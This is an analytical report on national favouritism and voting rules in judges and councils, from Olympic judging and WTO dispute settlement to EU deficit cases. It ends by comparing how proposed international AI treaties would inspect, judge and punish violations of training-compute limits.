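Sports provide hundreds of performances that are each scored by several judges, with a known nationality for every judge and athlete. Courts seldom provide comparable data. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, compared two Olympic sports. In both, judges gave higher scores to athletes from their own country than the other judges did. They also seemed to adjust their bias to the stakes, the amount of scrutiny and how subjective the score was.

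The rest of the panel reacted differently in each sport. Ski jumping judges partly compensated for a colleague's favouritism by giving the athlete lower marks. Figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and judge in blocs, which made the favouritism worse. At the 2002 Olympics, a French judge said her national federation had pressed her to favour the Russian pair over the Canadians, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*.

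Zitzewitz attributes part of the difference to who picks the judges. He explains in Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014) that the international ski federation chooses the Olympic judges and selects the least biased, while in skating the national federations choose them and select the most biased. Ski judges who hope to earn an Olympic place therefore behave better at minor competitions. Skating judges are more biased at minor competitions than at major ones, and possibly more biased than they would like to be.

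Better selection of judges does not remove national bias. Science Norway describes a later study of ski jumping in which judges gave jumpers from their own country about 0.22 points too much. Scores for a single jump typically varied by only 0.3 points. The bias was larger among judges from countries with a reputation for corruption.

The parallel with courts is closest for ad hoc judges, because the party that wants to win picks them. This suggests letting a body that cares about the whole court's reputation choose instead, although in international politics governments would again be the ones voting in that body.

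### What happens when votes are secret

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union hid which judge had given which score, to make vote trading harder. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reform. The reform also changed the scoring system, so secrecy may not have caused the increase, but it did not end the favouritism. Secrecy also stopped journalists and the public from identifying biased judges. The Union voted to end anonymous judging in 2016.

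The ICJ moved in the opposite direction. Since 1978 its rules have required judgments to name the judges in the majority. This had no obvious effect on ad hoc judges, who supported the state that appointed them about 91 per cent of the time in Suh's count for 1922 to 1967 and 88 per cent in Ma and Guo's cases. But the old system had never been very secret, because readers could usually work out the votes from the judges' written opinions.

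The skating reform is a reason not to assume that the ICAO Council's secret ballot reduces favouritism. A government can protect a friendly government more easily when nobody can see its vote.

Evidence from skating cannot show whether secrecy would help in a dispute about security. Skating judges face pressure from their own federations, but a country whose athlete gets low marks cannot retaliate by cutting off loans or weapons to the judge's country. Small states on a council do face such threats, so a council might gain more from secrecy than skating did, but no study has measured whether it does.

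### Courts and councils compared

No one has measured the bias of judges and ambassadors on the same scale. When their own state is a party, the difference is probably small, since judges support it about nine times in ten and governments can be expected to support themselves almost always. When their state is not a party, both judges and governments lean towards states like their own. Judges seem more willing than ambassadors to depart from their state's position, and a biased judge has much less power to determine the result.

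The Corfu Channel case came before both kinds of body. The Soviet veto protected Albania in the Security Council. At the ICJ, the Soviet judge, the Polish judge and the judge Albania had appointed also voted for Albania, but they lost 11 to five. All the judges, including the British one, also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters.

In 1986 the ICJ held by 12 votes to three that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by supporting rebels there. The American, British and Japanese judges dissented, but the judges from three of the United States' NATO allies, France, Italy and Norway, voted with the majority. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council that October to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution and the French government abstained, even though the French judge had ruled against the United States.

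Judges have been less detached about nuclear weapons. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued Britain, India and Pakistan for failing to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. Two years later the Court split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote dismissed it on the ground that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. All six judges from nuclear-armed states voted to dismiss. The legal argument may have persuaded them, and the Italian and Japanese judges accepted it too. But this is the kind of case in which one would expect judges to divide according to their states' stake in a precedent, if they ever do.

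Few such cases come before judges, because states choose which disputes reach a court. According to the 2004 draft, only about a third of all states had ever appeared before the ICJ by then, and the Court had never decided a case to which the Soviet Union or China was a party. France withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after a case about its nuclear tests, and the United States withdrew its own after the Court took up Nicaragua's complaint. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain still generally accepts the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2017 it excluded most disputes about nuclear weapons.

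As with the League, the missing cases probably make the ICJ look more impartial than it is. Settlements may have the opposite effect. Parties tend to settle when the law is clear, so the Court mostly hears hard cases, in which judges have more room to follow their sympathies.

Consent also affects whether states comply with a judgment. Ginsburg and McAdams found that states complied with 86 per cent of judgments when both parties had agreed to bring that particular dispute, 60 per cent when a treaty had given the Court jurisdiction in advance, and 40 per cent when jurisdiction rested on a general declaration. A treaty that obliged its members to accept a court's jurisdiction in advance would bring more of their serious disputes before judges, but the members would probably comply with a smaller share of the judgments.

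## What happened when the rules of judgment were changed

The effect of the rules is easier to see by comparing one organisation before and after it changed them, since its subject and most of its members stay the same. Comparing courts with councils cannot show how much their rules matter, because they hear different disputes. Even a before-and-after comparison is not an experiment, because governments rarely change such rules unless something else has already changed.

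### Trade rulings under the loser's veto

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in force from 1948, limited tariffs and other barriers to trade. A government that accused another of breaking the agreement could ask for a panel, usually of three or five trade experts, to report on the complaint. The report became binding only if all of GATT's members, including the accused government, adopted it by consensus. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec, 1999) explains that the accused government could veto every step, from the appointment of the panel to trade sanctions.

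Governments sparingly used their power to block reports against them. The WTO's *GATT disputes* counts 136 reports between 1948 and 1995, of which members adopted 96, or 71 per cent. The accused governments blocked 28 of the other 40, about a fifth of all reports.

Most governments also obeyed rulings against them. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) traced the outcomes of 67 rulings up to 1989 that found a violation. The complainant got full satisfaction in 45 cases, usually because the accused government removed the trade barrier. It got a partial remedy in 15 and no remedy in seven.

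These figures somewhat overstate GATT's success. Complainants dropped 27 of the 207 complaints because the accused party would not give way or because they had given in to its demands. Hudec and colleagues judged at least nine of these complaints valid. Counting those nine as failures and settlements as successes gives a success rate of 88 per cent. In the early years, GATT's managers also avoided cases they did not expect to win. Governments brought more sensitive complaints in the 1980s, and the share of violation rulings that led to at least a partial remedy fell from 100 to 83 per cent.

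Hudec argues that accused governments usually cooperated because governments, including the United States and the European Community, wanted a working system of rules. GATT's last years support his argument. By the end of 1990 governments had agreed on a new procedure without a veto, so blocking a ruling no longer endangered a system they would need later. Between 1990 and 1995 they adopted only 11 of 27 reports. Maggi and Morelli's model of voting would predict this, because a government loses little by refusing to cooperate when the arrangement is about to end.

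### Reverse consensus after 1995

The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over from GATT in 1995 and adopted reverse consensus, under which members can reject a panel's report only if all of them agree, including the government that won. The same rule applies to setting up panels and authorising sanctions. Losing governments also gained the right to appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing body of seven judges.

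Governments adopted this rule under pressure from the United States, not because they had become more willing to obey. In December 1988 they had decided to keep the loser's veto. But the United States had just strengthened Section 301, a law that let it punish trading partners it considered unfair without waiting for a GATT ruling. When others protested, it blamed the veto for making GATT too weak to protect American trade. Within a year, according to Hudec, the others agreed to give up the veto if the United States stopped judging its own disputes.

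No losing government has ever persuaded all the others to reject a report, so the new rule ended blocking at that step. It is harder to say whether the rule made governments more obedient. WTO officials have often put compliance at about 90 per cent, the same as GATT's 60 rulings out of 67, but the definitions of compliance may differ. Kucik, in *The Crisis in Geneva*, finds that American compliance fell from 65 to 46 per cent of rulings after a 2008 decision that strengthened the force of precedent. He reports this as a correlation, and the later cases may have been harder to comply with.

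The new agreements of 1995 also covered services and intellectual property, and the number of cases rose from about 16 a year in GATT's last years to about 30. If the new cases were more sensitive than the old ones, a similar rate of compliance could hide an improvement.

### How the United States stopped appeals

Members still choose appeal judges by ordinary consensus rather than reverse consensus, so one government can block any candidate. Judges serve four-year terms, renewable once. In 2016 the United States refused a second term to a South Korean judge because it objected to decisions he had taken part in. It has blocked all appointments since 2017. An appeal needs three judges, and on 11 December 2019 only one remained.

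Governments can still appeal, and a panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. Since nobody can hear the appeal, a losing government can again veto the ruling. The United States restored this veto for every member by keeping the Appellate Body empty, and has used it itself. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

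| Period | How a loser could stop a ruling | Rulings and compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1995 | By refusing to join the consensus | Members adopted 96 of 136 reports; 60 of 67 violation rulings up to 1989 led to at least a partial remedy |
| 1995–2019 | Only if every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it | No report rejected; American compliance fell from 65 to 46 per cent |
| Since December 2019 | By appealing to a body without judges | 25 such appeals by September 2026 |

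The WTO's legal director gave the last figure, as quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Four of those appeals came in the previous year. But many governments choose not to appeal. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that over two years members brought 22 new disputes, adopted five panel reports without appeal and settled eight other disputes. Sixty-one members, not including the United States, have joined an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals. It has resolved two appeals so far.

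The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says it is a myth that the system does not function, but admits that an appealed judgment "goes into the void" (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026)). She is right that it still functions, much as GATT did, for governments willing to be judged. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)).

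### Whether the judges went too far

The United States says the appeal judges created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Kucik found that the judges followed their own precedents 77 per cent of the time and extended them 10 per cent of the time. Extending a precedent does not necessarily go beyond the treaty, since any court has to fill gaps where the text is unclear.

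The American complaint does reflect a real drawback of reverse consensus, which protects mistaken rulings as firmly as correct ones. Governments can correct the judges' reading of a treaty by a three-quarters majority, but never have. A government that thought the judges were wrong had few remedies besides blocking appointments.

The United States had another, self-interested reason, because it is often the target of complaints. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma 2026) counts 327 complaints against the European Union, the United States, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025, of which 165 were against the United States. But the United States has also filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, so it lost a useful way to challenge other members. Comerma notes that scholars disagree about whether the main cause was overreach by the judges, a wider failure of WTO governance or the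 collapse of the political bargain behind the system.

Recent events fit the last explanation. In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent that the United States had imposed after Section 301 investigations. The United States objected, which under reverse consensus can delay the panel only until Brazil asks again. But it can still leave an unfavourable ruling without effect by appealing against it, so the losing side has a veto again. The other governments gave up their veto in 1989 to stop the United States from punishing them on its own judgment, and they now face duties imposed in that way again.

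### France and Germany in 2003

The European Union's budget rules limit a government's yearly deficit to 3 per cent of national income. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes action against a government that exceeds the limit, and until 2011 the finance ministers could act only if enough of them voted in favour. In November 2003, when France and Germany were both over the limit, the Commission proposed a step that would have brought them closer to fines.

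The treaty barred a minister from voting on his own country's case, but France could still vote on Germany's case and Germany on France's. For the decisive step against Germany, the other 11 euro countries together had 60 weighted votes, and the proposal needed 40. France and Italy had ten each, so they could block it with any third country, even Luxembourg, which had two. Recusal therefore did little to stop two accused states with the same interest from protecting each other, and they did not need an explicit deal because each knew that its own case was next.

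The proposal failed. The ministers instead adopted a weaker text that suspended the proceedings and welcomed the two governments' promises to bring their deficits below 3 per cent in 2005, according to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France*. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the weaker text.

The Commission sued the ministers. On 13 July 2004, in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission's claim over their failure to adopt its proposals was inadmissible, because a vote that falls short of the required majority produces no decision to annul. The court did annul the text the ministers had adopted instead, because they had departed from the treaty's procedure. The ministers could therefore decline to act, but could not suspend a case through a procedure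 of their own. King (2004) observed in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that this seemed to leave them free to ignore the Commission's next proposals as well.

The Commission did not test this. It announced in December 2004 that both countries were on track to meet the limit in 2005 and that no further steps were necessary (*Commissie*, 2004). But Germany exceeded the limit again in 2005. The Commission may have believed its forecast, or it may have seen no point in making another proposal that the ministers would block.

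### Who was lenient after 2011

Governments loosened the budget rules in 2005, then tightened them in 2011 during the euro debt crisis. Under the 2011 rules, a Commission proposal to fine a euro country passes unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. If that rule had applied in 2003, Germany's defenders would have needed 40 of the 60 votes to stop such a proposal, instead of 21.

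The new rule got its first serious test in July 2016, when the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. That decision allowed fines of up to 0.2 per cent of national income, but the Commission could propose less. It proposed zero for both countries, which reverse voting made as hard for the ministers to overturn as a fine, and in August they let the proposal stand.

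There were good reasons for leniency. Both countries were recovering from a severe crisis, about a fifth of Spain's workforce was unemployed, and a fine would have increased the deficits it was meant to punish. Neither country was among the EU's most powerful members. The Commission's treatment of France is harder to defend. In 2015 it recommended giving France two more years to meet the limit, and in May 2016 its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said France received leeway "because it is France".

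Some of the leniency moved from the ministers to the Commission. Before 2011 the Commission could take a hard line and leave the ministers to stop it, but afterwards it would have been largely responsible for any fine. The shift was only partial because the Commission had already dropped the French and German cases in 2004, and the ministers showed no wish to be stricter than the Commission in 2016. By then no government had paid a fine for an excessive deficit under either rule.

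### Judges chosen by striking names

The early United States tried to prevent partiality by taking verdicts away from its political council altogether. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, each state had one vote in Congress and could recall its delegates. Article IX therefore left disputes between states to judges, whom the two parties helped to choose:

1. The two states tried to agree on judges.
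2. If they failed, Congress named three people from each of the 13 states, or 39 in all.
3. The two states took turns striking out a name until 13 remained.
4. Congress drew seven to nine of these by lot, and any five of them could hear the case and decide by majority.

If a state stayed away or refused to strike names, the secretary of Congress struck them on its behalf, so a state could not stop the court by refusing to take part.

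When parties strike names from a list instead of appointing their own judges, each removes the other's supporters rather than choosing its own. Suppose that 13 of the 39 people favour one state, 13 favour the other and 13 are neutral. Each state strikes the 13 who favour its opponent, and only the neutral people remain. The method works less well when the list is lopsided. If 20 favour the first state, ten favour the second and nine are neutral, the final 13 will include seven who favour the first state. A panel of nine drawn from them will have a majority for that state about two-thirds of the time.

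South Carolina and Georgia used the method in 1786. An appendix in U.S. Reports, the official record of the Supreme Court's decisions, describes how the two states struck names from the list until 13 remained, and how nine of those were then drawn from a box. The states settled the following year, before the court chosen this way had heard the case.

Only Connecticut and Pennsylvania took a dispute through to a judgment, and they did not need to strike names. Both had colonial charters covering the Wyoming Valley, in what is now north-eastern Pennsylvania, and their settlers had fought over it for years. Pennsylvania asked Congress for a hearing. In June 1782 Connecticut moved to postpone the case until the war with Britain ended, but Congress refused and told the two states to choose judges by joint consent, which they did by 12 August. The striking procedure may still have helped them agree,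 because each state knew it would be used if they did not.

Five judges, none of them from either state, heard the case at Trenton, New Jersey. On 30 December 1782 they announced a unanimous decision for Pennsylvania without giving reasons. One of them, Cyrus Griffin, wrote years later that the judges had agreed beforehand that they would never explain the decision and that the minority would go along with the majority. So nobody can tell how divided they were or how well they reasoned.

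Connecticut accepted the loss. It later kept a large tract in what is now Ohio, which may have made the loss easier to accept. The two states also shared an army and an enemy, so their case is only weak evidence about how rival countries would behave.

The verdict did not end the conflict, because the judges had decided which state governed the valley but not who owned the farms. Pennsylvania tried to evict the Connecticut settlers, and the fighting resumed. Congress scheduled a second hearing for June 1784 but adjourned before the date, and U.S. Reports found no further trace of the case. In 1799 Pennsylvania passed a compromise that let many settlers keep their land and compensated the Pennsylvanians who claimed it.

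### Where obstruction goes next

The trade and budget cases suggest that when a rule stops governments from blocking one step, they turn to another that they still control. The United States could not veto rulings against it, so it blocked the appointment of appeal judges. In late 2019 it also held up the WTO's next budget until members agreed to limit spending on those judges. In the budget cases, governments that wanted leniency after 2011 had to get it from the Commission, which controlled the proposal.

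The WTO offers a fairly good test of this idea, because it has a fallback for appointing panels but not appeal judges. If the parties to a dispute cannot agree on a panel, the WTO's director-general can appoint its members, and panels have continued to form since 2019. Nobody can appoint appeal judges if WTO members disagree, and the appeals system failed. Article IX had a similar fallback in the secretary of Congress, and Connecticut could not delay its case by objecting.

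Powerful members do not always start obstructing as soon as they lose a veto. WTO appeals worked for 24 years, and in that time the United States lost many cases and complied with a large share of the rulings. GATT functioned for decades with a veto at every step. A fallback seems to matter most once a powerful member no longer values the system enough to restrain itself. The idea would look weaker if an organisation had removed a veto over sensitive verdicts and its strongest members had then obstructed no other step for several decades.

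The chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections do not count as such a case, because no government is known to have requested one and nobody has had a reason to obstruct them.

No fallback can replace a member that leaves. Japan was strong enough to quit the League, and the United States was strong enough to withdraw its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. A small state that depends on an organisation for loans, trade or protection usually cannot do the same, so strict rules of judgment may bind weak members more than strong ones.

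## What the proposals for an AI authority say about judging violations

No international body can yet rule that a state has developed AI it should not have, and governments have agreed on almost no limits on AI development. Several groups have drafted rules for a body that would enforce such limits, and two of the drafts specify voting majorities and deadlines. The drafts differ most on how to open an inquiry, establish the facts, declare a violation and choose the remedy, which are the steps where older organisations ran into trouble.

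### AI diplomacy in 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in May 2026 that it favoured an American-led international body that would include China. On 2 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, called in the Financial Times for a "simple framework", with a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Chesterman and Hall (2026), two academics who had served on the UN's advisory body on AI, objected in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that his article left out the UN. They wrote as delegates were gathering in Geneva for the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every country has a seat in that dialogue, but it is a forum for discussion and has no power to judge a state's conduct.

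The United States and China have meanwhile started their own talks. In late September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

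Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is the closest the two governments have come to a shared rule, but the agreement as he described it has no inspectors or judges.

The same day, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had spoken in July of a "symphony of international cooperation". The two governments still disagree about American restrictions on advanced chips, and their leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness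 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Trump's position makes it very unlikely, for now, that an authority could be created with the power to outvote the United States. His position is less of an obstacle to a deal between the two powers in which the United States keeps a veto, and one of the drafts proposes such a deal.

### Fifteen governments and a majority vote

The two most detailed drafts have links to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause a catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters offer it as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law, so its gaps are unsurprising.

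The treaty would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty's limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Any run of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many.

A numerical limit gives judges less room for favouritism than an undefined term like the IAEA's "non-compliance". The treaty uses numbers partly to avoid arguments over wording. A state also could not defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose, because the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

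An International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the limits. All members would sit in its conference, and 15 governments would sit on its Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the conference would elect the other ten from across the world's regions for two-year terms. Each government on the council would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

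Any member that suspects another of a violation can start a case. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the council to help adjudicate or request a challenge inspection. The council can also take up a case when the agency's staff find signs of a possible violation in intelligence from governments and whistleblowers.

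A majority of the council must approve a challenge inspection. The accused then has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No member has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, unless a majority of the council changes the limit.

If the council finds that a member broke the treaty, it also chooses the remedy. It can require more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which go as far as military strikes on data centres. The same majority could therefore decide every step of a case, from inspection to punishment. The IAEA Board, by contrast, has to leave sanctions to the Security Council.

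It is unclear how many votes the council would need to find a violation. An inspection requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight of the 15 members. A finding of violation falls under a general rule that all other decisions "require a majority". If a majority of those present is enough, six governments could find a violation, because the council can meet with ten members present. Even fewer could do so if abstentions do not count. The parties to Qatar's complaint at the ICAO Council argued over the same kind of question.

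The drafters give the permanent members of the Security Council fixed seats because they think the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed without those five states. They hope that working together in one agency would gradually build trust. But they accept that governments might not trust an organisation that its most powerful members could control. They mention an alternative in which the United States and China would begin with a narrow agreement and verify it themselves.

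### Two governments with a veto each

MIRI researchers developed that alternative in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps much of the earlier treaty, including its limit of 10²⁴ operations, but replaces the 15-member council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China.

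Under Article III, all "proactive" decisions of this council require consensus, so nothing changes if the two members disagree. Either member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's secretariat. Other states that join are bound by the limits and can raise complaints. The council may invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can change the rules faster when the technology changes. They also write that their council emulates the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but the resemblance is slight because that board decides by majority.

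Article X requires consensus for a challenge inspection too, so either the United States or China could block the inspection of a suspected secret site, including one on its own territory. But much of the fact-finding would not depend on such inspections. Article IV allows a training run of more than 10²² operations only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, so either government could prevent a declared run from starting. Article IX provides for American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose research comes close to the forbidden kind.

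The dispute procedure in Article XI is almost the same as in the earlier treaty, with the same deadlines for the accused and the same remedies. The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that a verdict on past conduct does not need consensus. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement suggests that consensus is needed, since it describes the council as governing by "unanimous consensus". It also calls the council a possible "neutral arbitrator". Two governments might be neutral in a dispute between two smaller states, but they could hardly be neutral when one of them has accused the other.

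### The accused keeps its vote

Neither draft has a recusal rule in its articles on the council, inspections, disputes or Protective Actions. A government with a seat could therefore vote on whether to inspect its own laboratories and whether it had broken the agreement. It would have one of 15 votes in the larger council, but a veto in the council of two.

Both proposals name the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for their challenge inspections. But they leave out its recusal rule and reverse its voting rule, so that an inspection needs the council's approval instead of going ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Neither proposal explains these changes. They may simply come from copying another organisation's rules, since the notes to the book's treaty trace its voting procedures to the IAEA, which also has no recusal rule.

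Under both drafts, the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must also approve the members of the inspection team. The secretariat would keep lists of approved inspectors, so governments could settle the names before any dispute arose. But unlike the WTO's rules for appointing panels, neither article has a fallback if a member approves nobody.

Members would find it hard to add a recusal rule later. The book's treaty treats a change to the voting procedures as an amendment, which every member has to accept. In the two-power draft, the council can adopt an amendment by itself, but only if both the United States and China agree. In either case, a government that expected to be accused could block the change.

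### Why each power would check for itself

The agency in the book's treaty is the main verifier. It keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it determines that a run broke the treaty. In that case, it gives all members enough information to decide for themselves. The treaty does not specify whether the staff or the council makes this determination. The choice matters a good deal, because staff who could announce a violation on their own would put pressure on governments before any vote.

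Scher and colleagues would instead require the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. Each government would then reach its own conclusions with the help of its intelligence services. They expect each side to suspect the other of hiding chips, and think neither would rely on anyone else's analysis. Separate analyses also mean that one government may catch something the other misses. They argue that giving the technical body its own intelligence service would be unprecedented, and also unnecessary because governments that understood the danger would spy on each other's AI projects anyway.

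The arrangement suits two rivals who distrust international staff, especially because the council can dismiss the head of the technical body. But two investigations can reach different conclusions, and the draft provides no third party to decide between them.

The proposal cites the American-Soviet arms control treaties as precedents. Under one of them, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two sides inspected each other and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles without any council to judge violations. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Russia denied it, and no international body ruled on the accusation. An agreement can therefore achieve a lot without impartial verdicts, as long as both sides want to keep it. That success may not carry over to software, though, because training runs are harder to count than missiles.

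### Force without a verdict

Both MIRI drafts also allow a member to act before the council decides. Under Article XII, a member with "credible evidence" that another state is trying to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions on its own. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Except in an emergency, the member must first try milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate against a measured response.

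The council reviews the action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use the same remedies as for any other violation. The state that attacked keeps its vote in this review, just as an accused state does. In the two-power draft, the council could not rule against an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

The drafters reply that states would defend themselves against such a threat whatever a treaty allowed. They think explicit rules deter violators better than unspoken ones and give other governments a standard for condemning abuse. They also hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they attack. But Article XI sets deadlines only for the accused, not for the council.

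The legal basis is also weak. The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when a state suffers an armed attack. Many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

One precedent is the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA Board had already found Iran in violation of its obligations, but it had not authorised any attack. A government whose laboratories have been attacked may find it hard to keep a promise not to retaliate. It could retaliate simply by shutting out the inspectors who are supposed to certify that the danger is over, as Iran has done.

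### A project in which votes follow investment

The research group Forethought has a different goal in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It wants governments to jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would give up training the most advanced models outside the project. Training runs without approval would be limited to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI drafts. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

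The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Governments would vote in proportion to their share of the project. The United States would get 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would get 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be for all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent for later investors. China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept that.

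Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty in the appendix classes enforcement as a major decision, along with whether a non-member is in good standing. The United States could block any major decision alone. If all the other founders voted with it, they would together have 67 per cent, just enough to pass one.

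For major decisions, the note's main text and its draft treaty both require two-thirds of the votes, but only the main text also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree. This difference could matter because companies may buy shares in the project but cannot vote. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, and their shares were left out of the vote count, the United States would hold exactly two-thirds of the votes. It could then declare a violation and enforce the decision on its own under the draft treaty, but would still need five other founders under the main text.

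Under the note's proposal, a country loses its good standing if it trains a model above the limit without permission, or if it attacks a member, for example by hacking. The other countries then stop all AI-related trade with it. Members accept oversight of their training runs, but the note names no inspectors, describes no procedure for making or answering an accusation, and has no recusal rule.

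Forethought relies more on physical controls than on verdicts to restrain the strongest member. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so nobody could run it without the consent of two-thirds of them. Nobody would have to prove a violation before using these controls, but someone would still have to decide when to use them, and a government could shut down the data centres out of fear or spite as easily as on good evidence.

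Forethought defends the American majority by arguing that the United States leads in AI and would probably dominate the outcome without a project. It prefers a coalition of democracies to a UN project, partly because the Security Council might deadlock. It concedes that having so few founders is unjust to most of the world's population. The unfairness would extend to verdicts, since a country outside the coalition would have its standing decided mainly by its rivals.

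### Agencies with nobody to judge

Chesterman and Hall propose an independent International Artificial Intelligence Agency open to the whole world. It would collect evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments regulate, and give them a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. A group of willing states could start it without waiting for everyone, so that the United States and China could not delay it.

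They propose no voting rule, complaints procedure or penalties. This is partly deliberate, because an agency that sets no binding limits has no violations to judge. The main problem, in their view, is that governments in both East and West have too little control over private companies. Governments would still have to decide how to react if the agency's monitoring showed that a member had concealed a serious incident. Altman's forum, as they describe it, doesn't settle this either.

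Certification would give standards some force without convicting anybody. Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed in 2023 an International AI Organization that would certify states whose oversight of AI met international standards. Other states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. A new applicant would have to show that it complies, so a deadlock among the judges would leave it without a certificate, whereas in the MIRI drafts a deadlock leaves the accused unpunished. This advantage largely disappears once a powerful state is certified, because somebody would then have to decide to revoke its certificate.

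### The designs side by side

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Forethought | Chesterman and Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens an inquiry | Any member can complain; a council majority approves inspections | Any member can complain; the United States and China must both approve inspections | No procedure | No procedure |
| Who finds the facts | The agency's staff, with intelligence from members | The United States and China separately, with a technical body | Unnamed overseers of members' training | An agency that monitors and shares information |
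| Who declares a violation | 15 governments, by majority | Two governments, by consensus | Member governments, by two-thirds of votes weighted by investment | Nobody |
| Who chooses the remedy | The same council, but any member may act alone first | The same council, but any member may act alone first | The same governments; the main penalty is exclusion from AI trade | Nobody |
| Can the accused vote? | Yes, if it has a seat | Yes, and it has a veto if it has a seat | Yes, if it is a member with voting shares | No vote on violations |

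### Questions left for the negotiators

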